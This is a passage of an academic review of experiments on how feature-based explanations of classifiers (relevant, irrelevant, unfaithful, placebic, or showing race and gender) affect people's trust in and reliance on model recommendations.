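| Checking the answer | Better decisions only if the features settle the answer | Better decisions if checking becomes easier |

The theories disagree most about irrelevant explanations. If people treat features as evidence, "Cat, because of the green sofa" should lower trust compared with the label "cat" alone, or at best leave it unchanged, but if people respond to the presence of a reason, it should raise trust. To test these predictions, an experiment needs a group that sees no explanation as well as groups that see relevant and irrelevant ones. A placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information, is a useful fourth condition.

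The theories also predict different effects when an irrelevant feature is displayed more clearly. If ease of processing makes claims feel true, users should trust the classifier more when a crisp red box marks the sofa than when a faint one does. If users treat features as evidence, the crisp box might lower trust, because more users will notice that it is in the wrong place. An experiment that varies both relevance and format could therefore show that a better format raises trust when the explanation is relevant and lowers it otherwise. Experiments that vary format alone could show either effect, depending on which features they display.

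Clear explanations could lead people to follow more correct advice either because clarity makes the advice feel true (fluency) or because it helps people spot mistakes (checking). People should follow wrong advice more often if fluency is the cause and less often if checking is, so measuring follow rates separately for correct and wrong advice would distinguish the two. A format that helps people check might even lower trust ratings while improving decisions, because users who catch more errors become more aware that the system makes mistakes.

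## Experiments that change which features an explanation shows

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, describes an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. The results suggested that a model can lose most of its users' trust when they learn that it relies on an irrelevant feature. This experiment and the studies that followed between 2019 and 2024 mostly examined small classifiers and simulated systems rather than the large language models people use now.

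Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like. The researchers first showed ten of its predictions, without explanations, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations of what had produced each prediction.

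The number of people who trusted the model to work well in the real world fell from 10 of the 27 before the explanations to three afterwards. The number who named snow or the background as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25.

Trust fell by a large amount, but the experiment doesn't establish why. It had no control group, so it can't rule out that some students changed their minds simply because the researchers asked the same question twice. Every student also went from seeing no explanation to seeing an irrelevant one. A second group that saw the same ten answers with the animals' heads highlighted would have shown whether trust fell because the explanations highlighted snow or because any explanation makes people more critical.

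### Relevance with accuracy held constant

The cat-and-dog experiment by Nourani and colleagues in 2019 had that second group. The boxes were hand-drawn and the classifier was simulated, so the researchers could change the explanations without changing the answers. Each of the 60 students saw one of six versions, which combined 95% or 70% accuracy with relevant boxes, irrelevant boxes or no boxes (a 2 × 3 between-subjects design). About 20 students saw each type of explanation.

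The researchers measured perceived accuracy through the students' predictions for 50 new photographs and through their direct estimates of the system's accuracy, from 0% to 100%. They subtracted the true accuracy from both measures, so a negative result means that the student underestimated the system. In the table, *F* is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and η² is the share of the total variation in students' errors that a factor accounts for.

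| | Predictions for 50 new photographs | Direct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of explanation type | *F*(2, 54) = 12.29, *p* < 0.001, η² = 0.285 | *F*(2, 54) = 4.48, *p* < 0.05, η² = 0.130 |
| Effect of system accuracy | *F*(1, 54) = 7.51, *p* < 0.01, η² = 0.087 | *F*(1, 54) = 5.31, *p* < 0.05, η² = 0.077 |
| Significant differences between explanation types | Irrelevant boxes below relevant boxes (*p* < 0.01) and below no boxes (*p* < 0.001) | Irrelevant boxes below no boxes (*p* < 0.05) |

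Irrelevant boxes lowered perceived accuracy, and there was no sign that this effect depended on the system's actual accuracy. Relevant boxes did not raise perceived accuracy compared with showing no boxes. A later paper, *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020), states that irrelevant boxes led to lower estimates than relevant ones on both measures, but the 2019 tests support this only for the predictions.

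The evidence that relevant boxes did not help is much weaker than the evidence that irrelevant boxes did harm. With 20 people per group, an experiment is likely to detect only differences close to a full standard deviation or larger, so this one could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There was also little room for a benefit, because a student who had watched a system get 95% of its answers right could overestimate its accuracy by at most five points.

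The irrelevant boxes lowered the students' estimates of the system's accuracy but did not necessarily make them worse. At 70% accuracy, students with relevant boxes or no boxes tended to overestimate the system, so a lower estimate could be closer to the truth. The harm is clearer for the 95% system, which students already tended to underestimate slightly.

The procedure probably strengthened the effect. After each photograph, students who saw a box had to rate how well it explained the label, so they could not ignore it. Users of a real system could ignore the boxes, and the two-route theory predicts that relevance would then matter less to them. The students without boxes did not answer this question, so the groups differed in more than what they saw.

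In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that people's trust in a model depends on the accuracy they observe. Nourani and colleagues rely partly on this finding to infer an effect on trust. The inference is reasonable, but the students in their study never had to decide whether to take the system's advice, and they saw only one format. Nourani and colleagues also conclude that understanding a system's logic matters more for trust than its track record. Their analysis does not test this, because it never compares how strongly the two influence perceived accuracy.

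*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people imagined that they ran a company's social media account and had to find offensive tweets. Each participant labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets with a classifier's help after being told that they were only "very similar" to the first set. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate; the researchers had trained the 3% version on reversed labels. It highlighted either the four words that had influenced it most, four random words or nothing. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable answers, about 32 in each of the nine groups.

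The table gives each group's average score on a 19-item trust questionnaire. The last two columns show how often participants switched to the classifier's label when it disagreed with their own.

| Classifier accuracy | Highlighted words | Trust score | Switched when the classifier was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Influential | 2.7 | 32% | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 19% | 17% |
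| 97% | None | 3.0 | 26% | 6% |
| 76% | Influential | 2.6 | 27% | 12% |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 19% | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 33% | 11% |
| 3% | Influential | 1.9 | 17% | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 25% | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 33% | 9% |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do. This holds across the whole range of classifiers, since trust without highlighting falls by one point between the best and the worst. But the worst classifier is wrong 97% of the time, and few developers would release it. Between the other two, trust without highlighting falls by 0.4 points, the same amount by which highlighting random words lowers trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy.

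As with the cats and dogs, no explanation raised reported trust above the level without an explanation. Highlighting random words had a less consistent effect. It lowered trust in the 76% classifier, while highlighting influential words did not. Both kinds of highlighting reduced trust in the 97% classifier equally. The researchers suggest that even the influential words may have disappointed people who expected the classifier to reason as they do. Highlighting made no detectable difference to trust in the 3% classifier because it was so bad.

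### When reported trust and behaviour disagree

Highlighting the influential words lowered the trust participants reported on the questionnaire but raised the trust they showed in their behaviour. Participants who used the 97% classifier without highlighting reported the most trust of any group, but they gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one only 6% of the time, compared with 36% among those who saw the influential words. Papenmeier and colleagues count such switches as "observed trust", and the difference was significant.

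The two results need not contradict each other. Someone may rate the system lower because the highlighted words seem odd, yet still be swayed by an insult highlighted in one tweet. But the 36% is based on little data. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong label. The gap between 36% and 6% therefore amounts to about ten people. The researchers describe the behavioural results as ambiguous and highly variable.

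Observed trust also doesn't count the switches that helped participants. With the 76% classifier, the gap between the switching rates for right and wrong advice was 22 percentage points without highlighting, 15 with influential words highlighted and 6 with random words highlighted. The gap was also widest without highlighting for the 97% and 3% classifiers, but one of the two rates in each of those comparisons again depends on about one tweet per person. If this pattern is real, highlighting influential words did not improve calibrated reliance and may have harmed it.

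### Irrelevant or unfaithful?

Random words are mostly irrelevant, because a word drawn by chance from an offensive tweet is usually not the offensive one. They are also unfaithful, because they are chosen without regard to the classifier. In a sufficiency test by Papenmeier and colleagues, the four influential words alone reproduced 97% to 100% of the classifier's original labels. Four random words reproduced 72% to 77%, compared with about half for guessing.

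Participants could not look inside the classifier, so unfaithful explanations could affect their trust only through what they saw. They might have noticed that a highlighted "the" or "today" has nothing to do with offence, which is a judgement of relevance, or noticed over several tweets that the highlighted words had no consistent relation to the labels. The experiment cannot separate these two possibilities. The paper recommends that future work test explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent how the model works.

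The video experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues has the same problem, though it used a real system and gave people a decision to make. The system answered questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. Its explanations marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and places the system had detected. The researchers recruited 160 online workers and assigned 40 to each of four conditions: no AI, answers alone, answers with the genuine explanations, and the same answers with explanations taken from other questions. Each person answered 20 questions and saw the correct answer after each one. The system got 16 of the 20 right.

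People who saw the genuine explanations made fewer errors than people who saw only the system's answers, and they agreed with the system more often. People who saw the borrowed explanations agreed with it less often than the answers-only group, and they made more errors than both that group and people who had no AI.

Nourani and colleagues read the borrowed-explanation results as under-reliance, and simple arithmetic bears them out. Suppose someone rejects *r* right answers and follows *w* wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions,

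errors = *r* + *w*, and agreement = (16 − *r* + *w*) ÷ 20.

People shown borrowed explanations made more errors and agreed with the system less, which is possible only if they rejected more of its right answers. These two measures do not support the paper's other claim, that genuine explanations helped people identify the system's mistakes. Fewer errors and more agreement imply that people rejected fewer right answers, but they could have caught either more or fewer of the system's mistakes.

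The researchers attribute the under-reliance to distrust, but the three groups that saw the system's answers did not differ significantly in their predictions of its success (*F*(2, 115) = 0.40) or their direct estimates of its accuracy (*F*(2, 115) = 1.9). A simpler possibility, which requires no loss of trust, is that people checked the answer by jumping to the marked stretch of video, which was the wrong place to look, and answered "no" when they found no orange there. That would also explain why people with borrowed explanations worked faster than people with answers alone. In the cat-and-dog experiment, students could see the whole animal at once, so a misplaced box could not hide the evidence from them.

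### Plausible reasons for random answers

An explanation can also be unfaithful while pointing to features that look sensible. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, told 162 people that a system called SAL3 would help them label data. SAL3 actually guessed at random, and the researchers selected cases on which it was right exactly half the time. Each participant judged eight cases from two of three subjects: a person's risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day in an Australian town, and whether water was safe to drink. Participants gave an answer, saw SAL3's, and could then change their own.

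One group saw only SAL3's answers, while the other also saw explanations that an algorithm had assembled from similar past cases. One explanation was that 86.36% of people with similar values for features such as age, heart disease and blood glucose were also at low risk of a stroke. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported SAL3's answer, the algorithm produced a counterfactual, which presented features as ones that would have changed the answer had they been different. SAL3 had used none of these features.

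The explanations made people more willing to say they trusted the system (odds ratio 2.68, 95% confidence interval 1.36 to 5.31) and more confident in their final answers. They also roughly doubled the odds that someone who disagreed with SAL3 would switch to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56), though this interval only just excludes no effect. A person's initial confidence mattered far more for switching. People with no confidence in their first answer switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one, while confident people switched about 10% of the time without an explanation and 14% with one.

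It is unclear whether the extra switching led to worse decisions, because the main analysis counts switches towards right and wrong answers together. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will be right half the time with a system like SAL3, however often they follow it. The harm is easier to see in participants' confidence, which rose without reason. An observant participant could also have learned something from the type of explanation, because in the four stroke cases both right answers came with a percentage and both wrong ones with a counterfactual.

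Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations raise trust mainly when users cannot judge the answers for themselves. That would explain why their result differs from those of the earlier experiments, which used tasks most people can judge, such as recognising a cat or an insult. But the studies differ in their participants, measures and types of explanation, so the comparison is only suggestive. A single experiment with an easy and a hard version of the same task would be a better test.

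The following table sorts the explanations by relevance and faithfulness. It assumes that the words that most influenced the tweet classifiers were mostly relevant, although nobody asked participants to rate how relevant those words were.

| | Relevant features | Irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | Papenmeier and colleagues: the most influential words. Nourani and colleagues: the video evidence for the answer | Ribeiro and colleagues: snow behind the wolves |
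| **Unfaithful** | Sadeghi and colleagues: health, weather and water data that SAL3 ignored | Papenmeier and colleagues: random words. Nourani and colleagues: video evidence for another question |

The tweet and video experiments compare explanations from opposite corners of the table, so both properties change at once. To isolate relevance, researchers would have to compare two explanations from the same row. For example, they could train one classifier that responds to ears and another that responds to sofas, then test both on photographs where they give the same answers. The hand-drawn boxes over cats and dogs come closest to this, but they don't fit in the table because they were not based on a model.

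### Reasons that name no relevant feature

SAL3's explanations might have raised trust because they named sensible features, or just because people like to get a reason. Sadeghi and colleagues had no group that could distinguish the two, such as one whose explanations named irrelevant features or none. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) used explanations that named no features as a comparison, following Langer's photocopier study.

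In one experiment, 30 people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a diet for their mother. The scenario described her as a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. Ten people used the app without explanations. Another ten saw placebic explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten saw real explanations. These stated that the app calculated calorie and nutritional needs from the mother's details, and they gave the certainty of a recommendation.

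Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody without an explanation chose it, but four people in each of the other two groups did.

These numbers fit the theory that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. However, the placebic explanation for the meals combined an empty reason, "since it was calculated by the algorithm", with a claim that people would get the best result with the recommended meal. The four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A fairer comparison would have given everyone the same claim and varied only the reason. With ten people per group, a difference between zero and four could also be chance, and Eiband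 and colleagues ran no significance tests.

If the result holds up, it is compatible with the harm done by irrelevant boxes, because a placebic explanation gives users nothing to object to, whereas a box over a sofa marks a specific feature that they can recognise as wrong. The presence of a reason cannot fully explain users' trust, since the students who saw irrelevant boxes had a reason for every label and still thought less of the system than those who had none.

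### From a doubtful feature to an overridden answer

People may not act on their doubts even if irrelevant features lower their trust, as the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues illustrates. Participants first judged 16 incomes or biographies on their own and later judged them again with the system's predictions, half with feature attributions and half with similar past cases. The researchers chose these 16 so that the system was right on ten and wrong on six.

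In 17 cases in the biography task, a participant who had been right alone then saw a wrong prediction with a feature attribution. Participants abandoned their right answer in ten of these cases. In three of the ten, they agreed with the explanation, and in another three they said they had no strong view of the answer. In the other four, they followed the prediction even though they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless.

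In the income task, participants abandoned their correct answer in eight of 14 such cases. In five of those eight, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the system. In the other three, they found the explanation agreeable but had looked at only some of its features.

Disagreement with an explanation also led people away from right answers. In 95 cases across the two tasks, participants saw a feature attribution after giving a right first answer, and the system's prediction was also right. In six of these cases, the participant switched to a wrong answer, mostly because they disagreed with a detail such as the exact weight of a feature. Nobody made this mistake when the explanation showed similar past cases. People who look at a bar chart of a dozen weights will probably find at least one they would have set differently, but that is poor evidence that the prediction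 is wrong.

Participants' ideas of what was relevant also changed as they looked. One participant saw that the system had labelled a biography "professor" while highlighting medical words, reasoned that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. This was sensible, but it shows how freely people can reinterpret a feature until it supports the answer. This is easier with a word such as "surgery" than with a green sofa.

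Chen and colleagues did not vary relevance, and the numbers in each category are small. They also had no condition in which people saw the system's predictions without explanations. When participants followed wrong predictions more often than they had made the same mistakes alone, the cause may have been the predictions rather than the explanations. The think-aloud comments are more informative than the totals, though speaking aloud probably made participants give the explanations more attention.

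### When an irrelevant feature should lower trust

The students were right to stop trusting the wolf classifier, because it would have failed on any wolf photographed in summer, and the explanation accurately showed why. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people without technical training can make this kind of judgement. They trained two classifiers to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied heavily on irrelevant clues, such as authors' names and message headers. They trained the second on data from which they had removed many of these clues.

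| | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages about religion |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who saw only the first column would choose the original classifier. Online workers saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with up to six words for each of six documents, and chose which classifier would do better in the real world. Each group of 100 workers saw explanations produced in a different way, and every version helped people pick the cleaned classifier. In another experiment, workers marked words in the original classifier's explanations that it should ignore. Retraining it without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. The workers' judgments of relevance were therefore a better guide to performance on other data than the usual accuracy test.

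Whether to distrust the original classifier still depends on where it will be used. For sorting more posts from the same newsgroups, it is 5.4 percentage points more accurate than the cleaned one, even though it relies on irrelevant clues. If a share *q* of the new documents resembles the web pages, the original's accuracy is 94.0 − 36.7*q* and the cleaned classifier's is 88.6 − 19.6*q*, so the cleaned one is more accurate once *q* exceeds about 32%. Participants in the wolf experiment and the newsgroup comparison were asked about the "real world", so they had good reason to expect new conditions. In the cat-and-dog experiment, the new photographs were of the same kind as the old ones, so on the Bayesian view the 95% system's record should have outweighed the boxes almost completely.

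Distrusting a system because of its explanations also makes sense only if the explanations are faithful. In the video experiment, people had good reason to doubt the borrowed explanations but not the answers, which were still right 80% of the time. Users of a real system seldom know whether the explanation or the answer is wrong. They could find out by counting the system's right answers, if they learn the outcomes, or a developer could test the explanations before release.

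A classifier can give a correct answer for a bad reason. The wolf classifier relied on the background in all ten photographs the students saw, and it was right about eight of them. A student who reversed every answer for that reason would have been right about only two.

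## Experiments in which the explanation shows race or gender

The wolf classifier's reliance on snow was a reason to doubt its accuracy, whereas gender can help a classifier predict correctly. In the online biographies that Schoeffer and colleagues used in their 2024 study, women make up 60% of the teachers and 45% of the professors. On an even mix of the two jobs, someone who guessed "teacher" for every woman and "professor" for every man would be right 57.5% of the time, and might do just as well next year. Most people would still call gender a bad reason for guessing that a particular woman is a teacher.

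Race and gender are protected attributes, meaning that anti-discrimination law or ordinary morality bars their use in certain decisions. A protected attribute can be relevant, in that it predicts the outcome, and still seem like an illegitimate reason for a decision. Showing people an explanation that includes one therefore tests whether they use features only to judge how accurate the model is, or also to judge whether its decision is legitimate. Three experiments published between 2020 and 2024, all with small classifiers, bear on this question.

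### Two models with the same recommendations

Schoeffer and colleagues asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus of five pence for each correct answer. A third of them saw only the system's recommendation. The rest also saw highlighted words, blue for those that pointed to "professor" and orange for those that pointed to "teacher". Words that influenced the recommendation more had a stronger colour.

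The highlights came from one of two models with separate vocabularies. One model could use only 543 words that are unusually common in the biographies of professors or teachers of both genders, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other could use only 214 words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", but also "dance" and "engineering". The researchers picked 14 biographies on which the two models gave the same answer with similar confidence. Participants in the two groups therefore got the same recommendations in the same format, and only the highlighted words differed. They also kept both models simple so that the highlights would be faithful, unlike the irrelevant explanations in the tweet and video experiments.

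The system was right about eight of the 14 people. It followed the stereotype in all six of its mistakes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. *On Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, an early version of the paper, reported the same design and main findings in February 2023.

### More overrides, but not better ones

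After the task, participants who had seen highlights rated the system's fairness from 1 to 5. They judged whether its procedures were free of bias, whether they upheld ethical standards, and whether it was fair to consider the highlighted words.

| | No explanation | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rating | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
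| Right advice overridden, compared with no explanation | | No clear difference (*p* = 0.374) | More often (*p* = 0.012) |
| Wrong advice overridden, compared with no explanation | | Perhaps less often (*p* = 0.097) | No clear difference |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). The published error rates and accuracy imply that participants without an explanation overrode roughly half of the wrong recommendations and a third of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Neither kind of highlighting made them better at this.

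Participants who saw gendered words overrode the system more often than those who saw task-relevant words (*p* = 0.005). Gallaga reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary published by the University of Texas at Austin. Since accuracy was one percentage point higher in the gendered group, about 2.8 of the 4.5 extra overrides per 100 decisions corrected a mistake and 1.7 introduced one. This net gain of one correct decision per 100 could easily be due to chance.

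A highlighted "she" is a reason to doubt the model, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular woman is a teacher, because the word is just as prominent in the biographies of women the system has labelled correctly as in those of women it has labelled wrongly. Participants pushed against the stereotype by becoming more likely to reject "teacher" for a woman, whatever her real job was.

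The extra overrides reduced accuracy only slightly because the researchers had deliberately chosen hard cases. When a system is right 57% of the time, 4.5 extra overrides per 100 decisions, made at random, reduce the number of correct decisions by only about 0.6. If the system were right 90% of the time, they would reduce it by 3.6.

### How the errors moved between men and women

Schoeffer and colleagues focused mainly on distributive fairness, which concerns outcomes, and measured it as the gap between the error rates for men and women. Without human intervention, the system would have mislabelled three of the four men teachers and three of the four women professors, but none of the three women teachers or three men professors.

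This pattern was already weaker in the decisions of participants who saw no explanation. They mistook 58.9% of the male teachers for professors, compared with 39.9% of the female teachers, a gap of 19.0 percentage points. They mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of the male professors, a gap of 19.3 points.

Gendered highlights narrowed both gaps, the second to 9.7 points. Participants made fewer mistakes about women professors but more about men professors, so the overall error rate did not fall.

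Task-relevant highlights widened both gaps. Participants who saw highlighted words such as "research", which looks like a good reason to call a man a professor, corrected fewer of the system's mistakes about men (*p* = 0.011). The highlights were accurate and seemed sensible, but the bias lay in the pattern of mistakes across many people, which a list of words from one biography cannot show. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2019 that such gaps persist even when a model's input contains no pronouns or other explicit signs of gender.

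Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that task-relevant highlights reinforced stereotypes. This conclusion fits the results for men better than those for women. Participants who saw these highlights overrode more of the correct recommendations about women (*p* = 0.013) and mistook more women teachers for professors, which runs against the stereotype. They seem to have leaned towards "professor" for everybody, and more strongly for men.

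### Perceived fairness as a path from features to reliance

The experiment suggests that features might affect reliance because people who see a gendered word judge the system unfair and therefore follow it less. The effect on perceived fairness is well supported, because the researchers assigned the highlights at random and the fairness ratings differed by a full point.

The second step rests on a correlation between perceived fairness and overrides. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, and those who gave the highest overrode 31%. If the relationship is linear, overrides fall by about five percentage points for each point on the fairness scale. The ratings of the group that saw gendered words and the other group were one point apart, so perceived fairness alone would predict a difference of about five percentage points in overrides, close to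 the 4.5 that Gallaga reports. The correlation also appeared within the group that saw gendered words, so it does not merely reflect the difference between the groups.

But participants rated fairness after they had finished the task, so someone who had rejected half of the recommendations may have rated the system as less fair to justify rejecting them. In either case, perceived fairness was related only to how often people overrode the system. The balance of helpful and harmful overrides was about the same at every level of perceived fairness.

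### The same bail model, with and without race

A protected attribute can have a very large effect on users' attitudes, as distinct from their behaviour. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a model that predicts whether defendants will flee or commit another crime if released on bail. The model used race and gender. The participants were law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions, whom the paper calls domain experts. In a preliminary survey, 47 of them said which of 37 features such a model should use. They most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most often chose to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

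Later, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 70% |
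| Third explanation | Absent | Shown | 88% |

There were only about ten students per row, but a difference between one in ten and at least seven in ten is too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 70% and 88% is only about two people, so the experiment doesn't show that including the jail and court record helped. Adding the record made no visible difference when race and gender were present. As with the boxes over cats and dogs, a feature that people objected to reduced trust more than a feature they approved of increased it.

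All the explanations described the same model, and each matched its output in 97% to 99% of test cases. Such agreement is much weaker than faithfulness, because other features are correlated with race and gender, and an explanation can therefore reproduce nearly every prediction while leaving out the features the model used. The students who saw the second or third explanation mostly accepted the model, though the other students' responses suggest they would have rejected it if they had known how it worked. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this.

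Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more students question the model, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. None of the students had to judge a defendant with the model's help, so the experiment shows what they would approve of but not how they would use a recommendation.

### Bias carried by a correlated feature

A model that isn't given gender can still treat women worse by using a proxy, a feature correlated with the protected attribute, such as attendance at a women's college. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice this kind of bias in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They took real loan records from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a gender, so that 60% of the men but only 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then assigned the borrowers universities,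 including women's colleges, that partly revealed their gender.

The 350 participants each judged ten loan applicants with a model's recommendations. They saw either the applicant's gender or university. Some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant. The model approved 40% of the women and 60% of the men, so the ratio of the approval rates was 0.67. A ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of discrimination under United States employment guidelines.

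Nobody had mentioned fairness to the participants at this stage. Those who saw gender in the chart rated the system about 0.9 points less fair on a five-point scale than those who saw gender without a chart. Participants who saw a university in the chart did not rate the system as less fair. They saw that the model had lowered an applicant's score for attending Bryn Mawr, a women's college, but most apparently didn't connect this with gender. In their written comments, people without a chart gave their own opinions of the universities, while people with one tended to repeat the model's assessment. One of those with a chart wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

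Both kinds of chart made decisions less equal. Participants approved women less often with a chart than without one, by 13 percentage points when the chart showed gender and by 7 when it showed the university. Approvals of men did not clearly change. So participants who saw gender in the chart followed the bias even though they recognised it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the recommendations. They also cite a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Wang and colleagues, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after the model stopped giving advice.

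All participants then learned that the model had favoured men, and judged ten more applicants. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women; the others learned only that, in general, models can discriminate through proxies.

| Change | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chart added | Fairness rating down 0.9; approval ratio down 0.13 | No clear change in rating; ratio down 0.10 |
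| Bias disclosed, no chart | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias disclosed, with chart | No clear change in rating or ratio | Rating down 0.4; ratio up 0.10 |
| Bias and college link disclosed, no chart | Not tested | Rating down 0.4; no clear change in ratio |
| Bias and college link disclosed, with chart | Not tested | Rating down 0.7; ratio up 0.16 |

Disclosure made people's decisions more equal only when they also had a chart of how the model assessed each applicant. The chart alone had lowered the approval ratio. Participants with both a chart and a disclosure had about the same ratio as participants with neither, so the disclosure seems mainly to have reversed the chart's effect.

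Even these results may overstate the effect of disclosure. Every participant received some version of it between the two rounds, so people might have changed with practice alone. Telling participants about the 0.8 threshold also hints at what the researchers would like them to do. Some resisted the hint, including one who wrote after a disclosure that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

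The lending results complicate the idea that people override a system when they perceive it as unfair. Compared with no explanation, showing gender led participants to reject more recommendations in the biography experiment, but to adopt more of the model's bias in the lending experiment. One possible reason is that the explanations for the gendered biography model showed only gendered words, whereas the lending chart also showed factors that seem legitimate, such as the size of the loan and the applicant's job. Participants who disliked the gender bar could therefore still find reasons to agree. Lay people may also find it harder to judge whether someone will repay a loan than whether someone is a professor, which would make them more likely to follow the recommendation. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether either reason is correct.

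### A judgement about procedure

A law student who rejects the bail model could reply that it is wrong to detain someone partly because of their race, however accurate the model is (it was right in about 83% of test cases). On this view, distrusting a model because it uses a protected attribute is a moral judgement about procedure, and criticising that distrust as a poor estimate of reliability is a category mistake.

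The fairness questions in the biography experiment were about bias and ethics, and the bail question was about deployment, so a low score on either needn't imply any belief about accuracy. In the lending experiment, the researchers made gender predict repayment, although United States law forbids lenders to use it. Participants who saw a chart and approved more women after the full disclosure lost one or two percentage points of estimated accuracy. Accepting that loss for the sake of equal treatment is not a misunderstanding.

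But people's objections seem to be partly about results, not only about procedure. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people became more willing to accept a sensitive feature after learning that it made the model more accurate, or that it evened out the error rates between groups. Such objections rest partly on beliefs about results, and those beliefs can be mistaken. In the lending experiment, seeing gender in the chart also made participants think the system worked less well, which is closer to a judgement of reliability.

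Participants who took the highlighted pronouns as a sign of a poor model were right in general. On biographies outside its training data, the gendered biography model had an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the task-relevant model. But on the 14 biographies that participants saw, the two models gave the same answers, so the gendered model was no worse.

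Even someone who objects to the model on purely moral grounds must still decide what to do with a particular recommendation. If they think gender shouldn't count, the natural response is to disregard the recommendation and judge the person on the rest of the evidence, as some participants in the lending experiment wrote that they had tried to do. Changing "teacher" to "professor" because the person is a woman still lets gender count, but in the opposite direction. Neither the biography nor the lending experiment collected people's unaided answers, so it is hard to tell how many participants disregarded the advice and how many reacted against it. In the biography experiment, at least some participants seem to have reacted against the advice, because the additional overrides went mainly against the stereotype.

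Whether such a reaction makes outcomes fairer depends on the system's existing errors. It narrowed the gaps in the biography experiment because the researchers had chosen cases in which every mistake followed the stereotype. If the system had made equally many mistakes in each direction for men and women, the same overrides would have opened a gap. A model may even use a protected attribute in a way that benefits a protected group. For example, women are re-arrested less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender can overstate their risk. A judge who overrode a more accurate score because its explanation showed gender could detain more women who should have been released.

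## Experiments that change only how an explanation is presented

A developer who wants an explanation to show different features usually has to change the model or misreport it. Changing the format is far easier, but it usually changes the content too. Several experiments have tried to vary only the presentation. In the one with the largest effect, however, one version also let participants see information that the other did not show.

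### When two formats carry the same information

A simple test of whether two versions of an explanation differ only in presentation is whether someone who saw either one could produce the other. Suppose a system recommends approving a loan, and SHAP gives income a contribution of +0.30, existing debt −0.20 and length of employment +0.05. A bar chart labeled with these numbers and a sentence listing all three pass the test. The same chart and the sentence "Approved mainly because of income, despite existing debt" fail, because the sentence leaves out information needed to draw the chart. People who see the chart therefore learn more.

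Even two charts of the same attribution can differ in the information they convey as well as in format. Collaris, Liang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* that SHAP's waterfall and force plots convey more than a standard bar chart, for instance that the features' contributions add up.

Two formats that give the same information may still differ in how much effort they take to use, and an experiment on format should vary that effort. Researchers could check for differences in information and effort by asking a separate group questions such as "Which feature counted most?" with no time limit. The information differs if people can answer with only one of the formats, while only the effort differs if they can answer with both but need longer with one.

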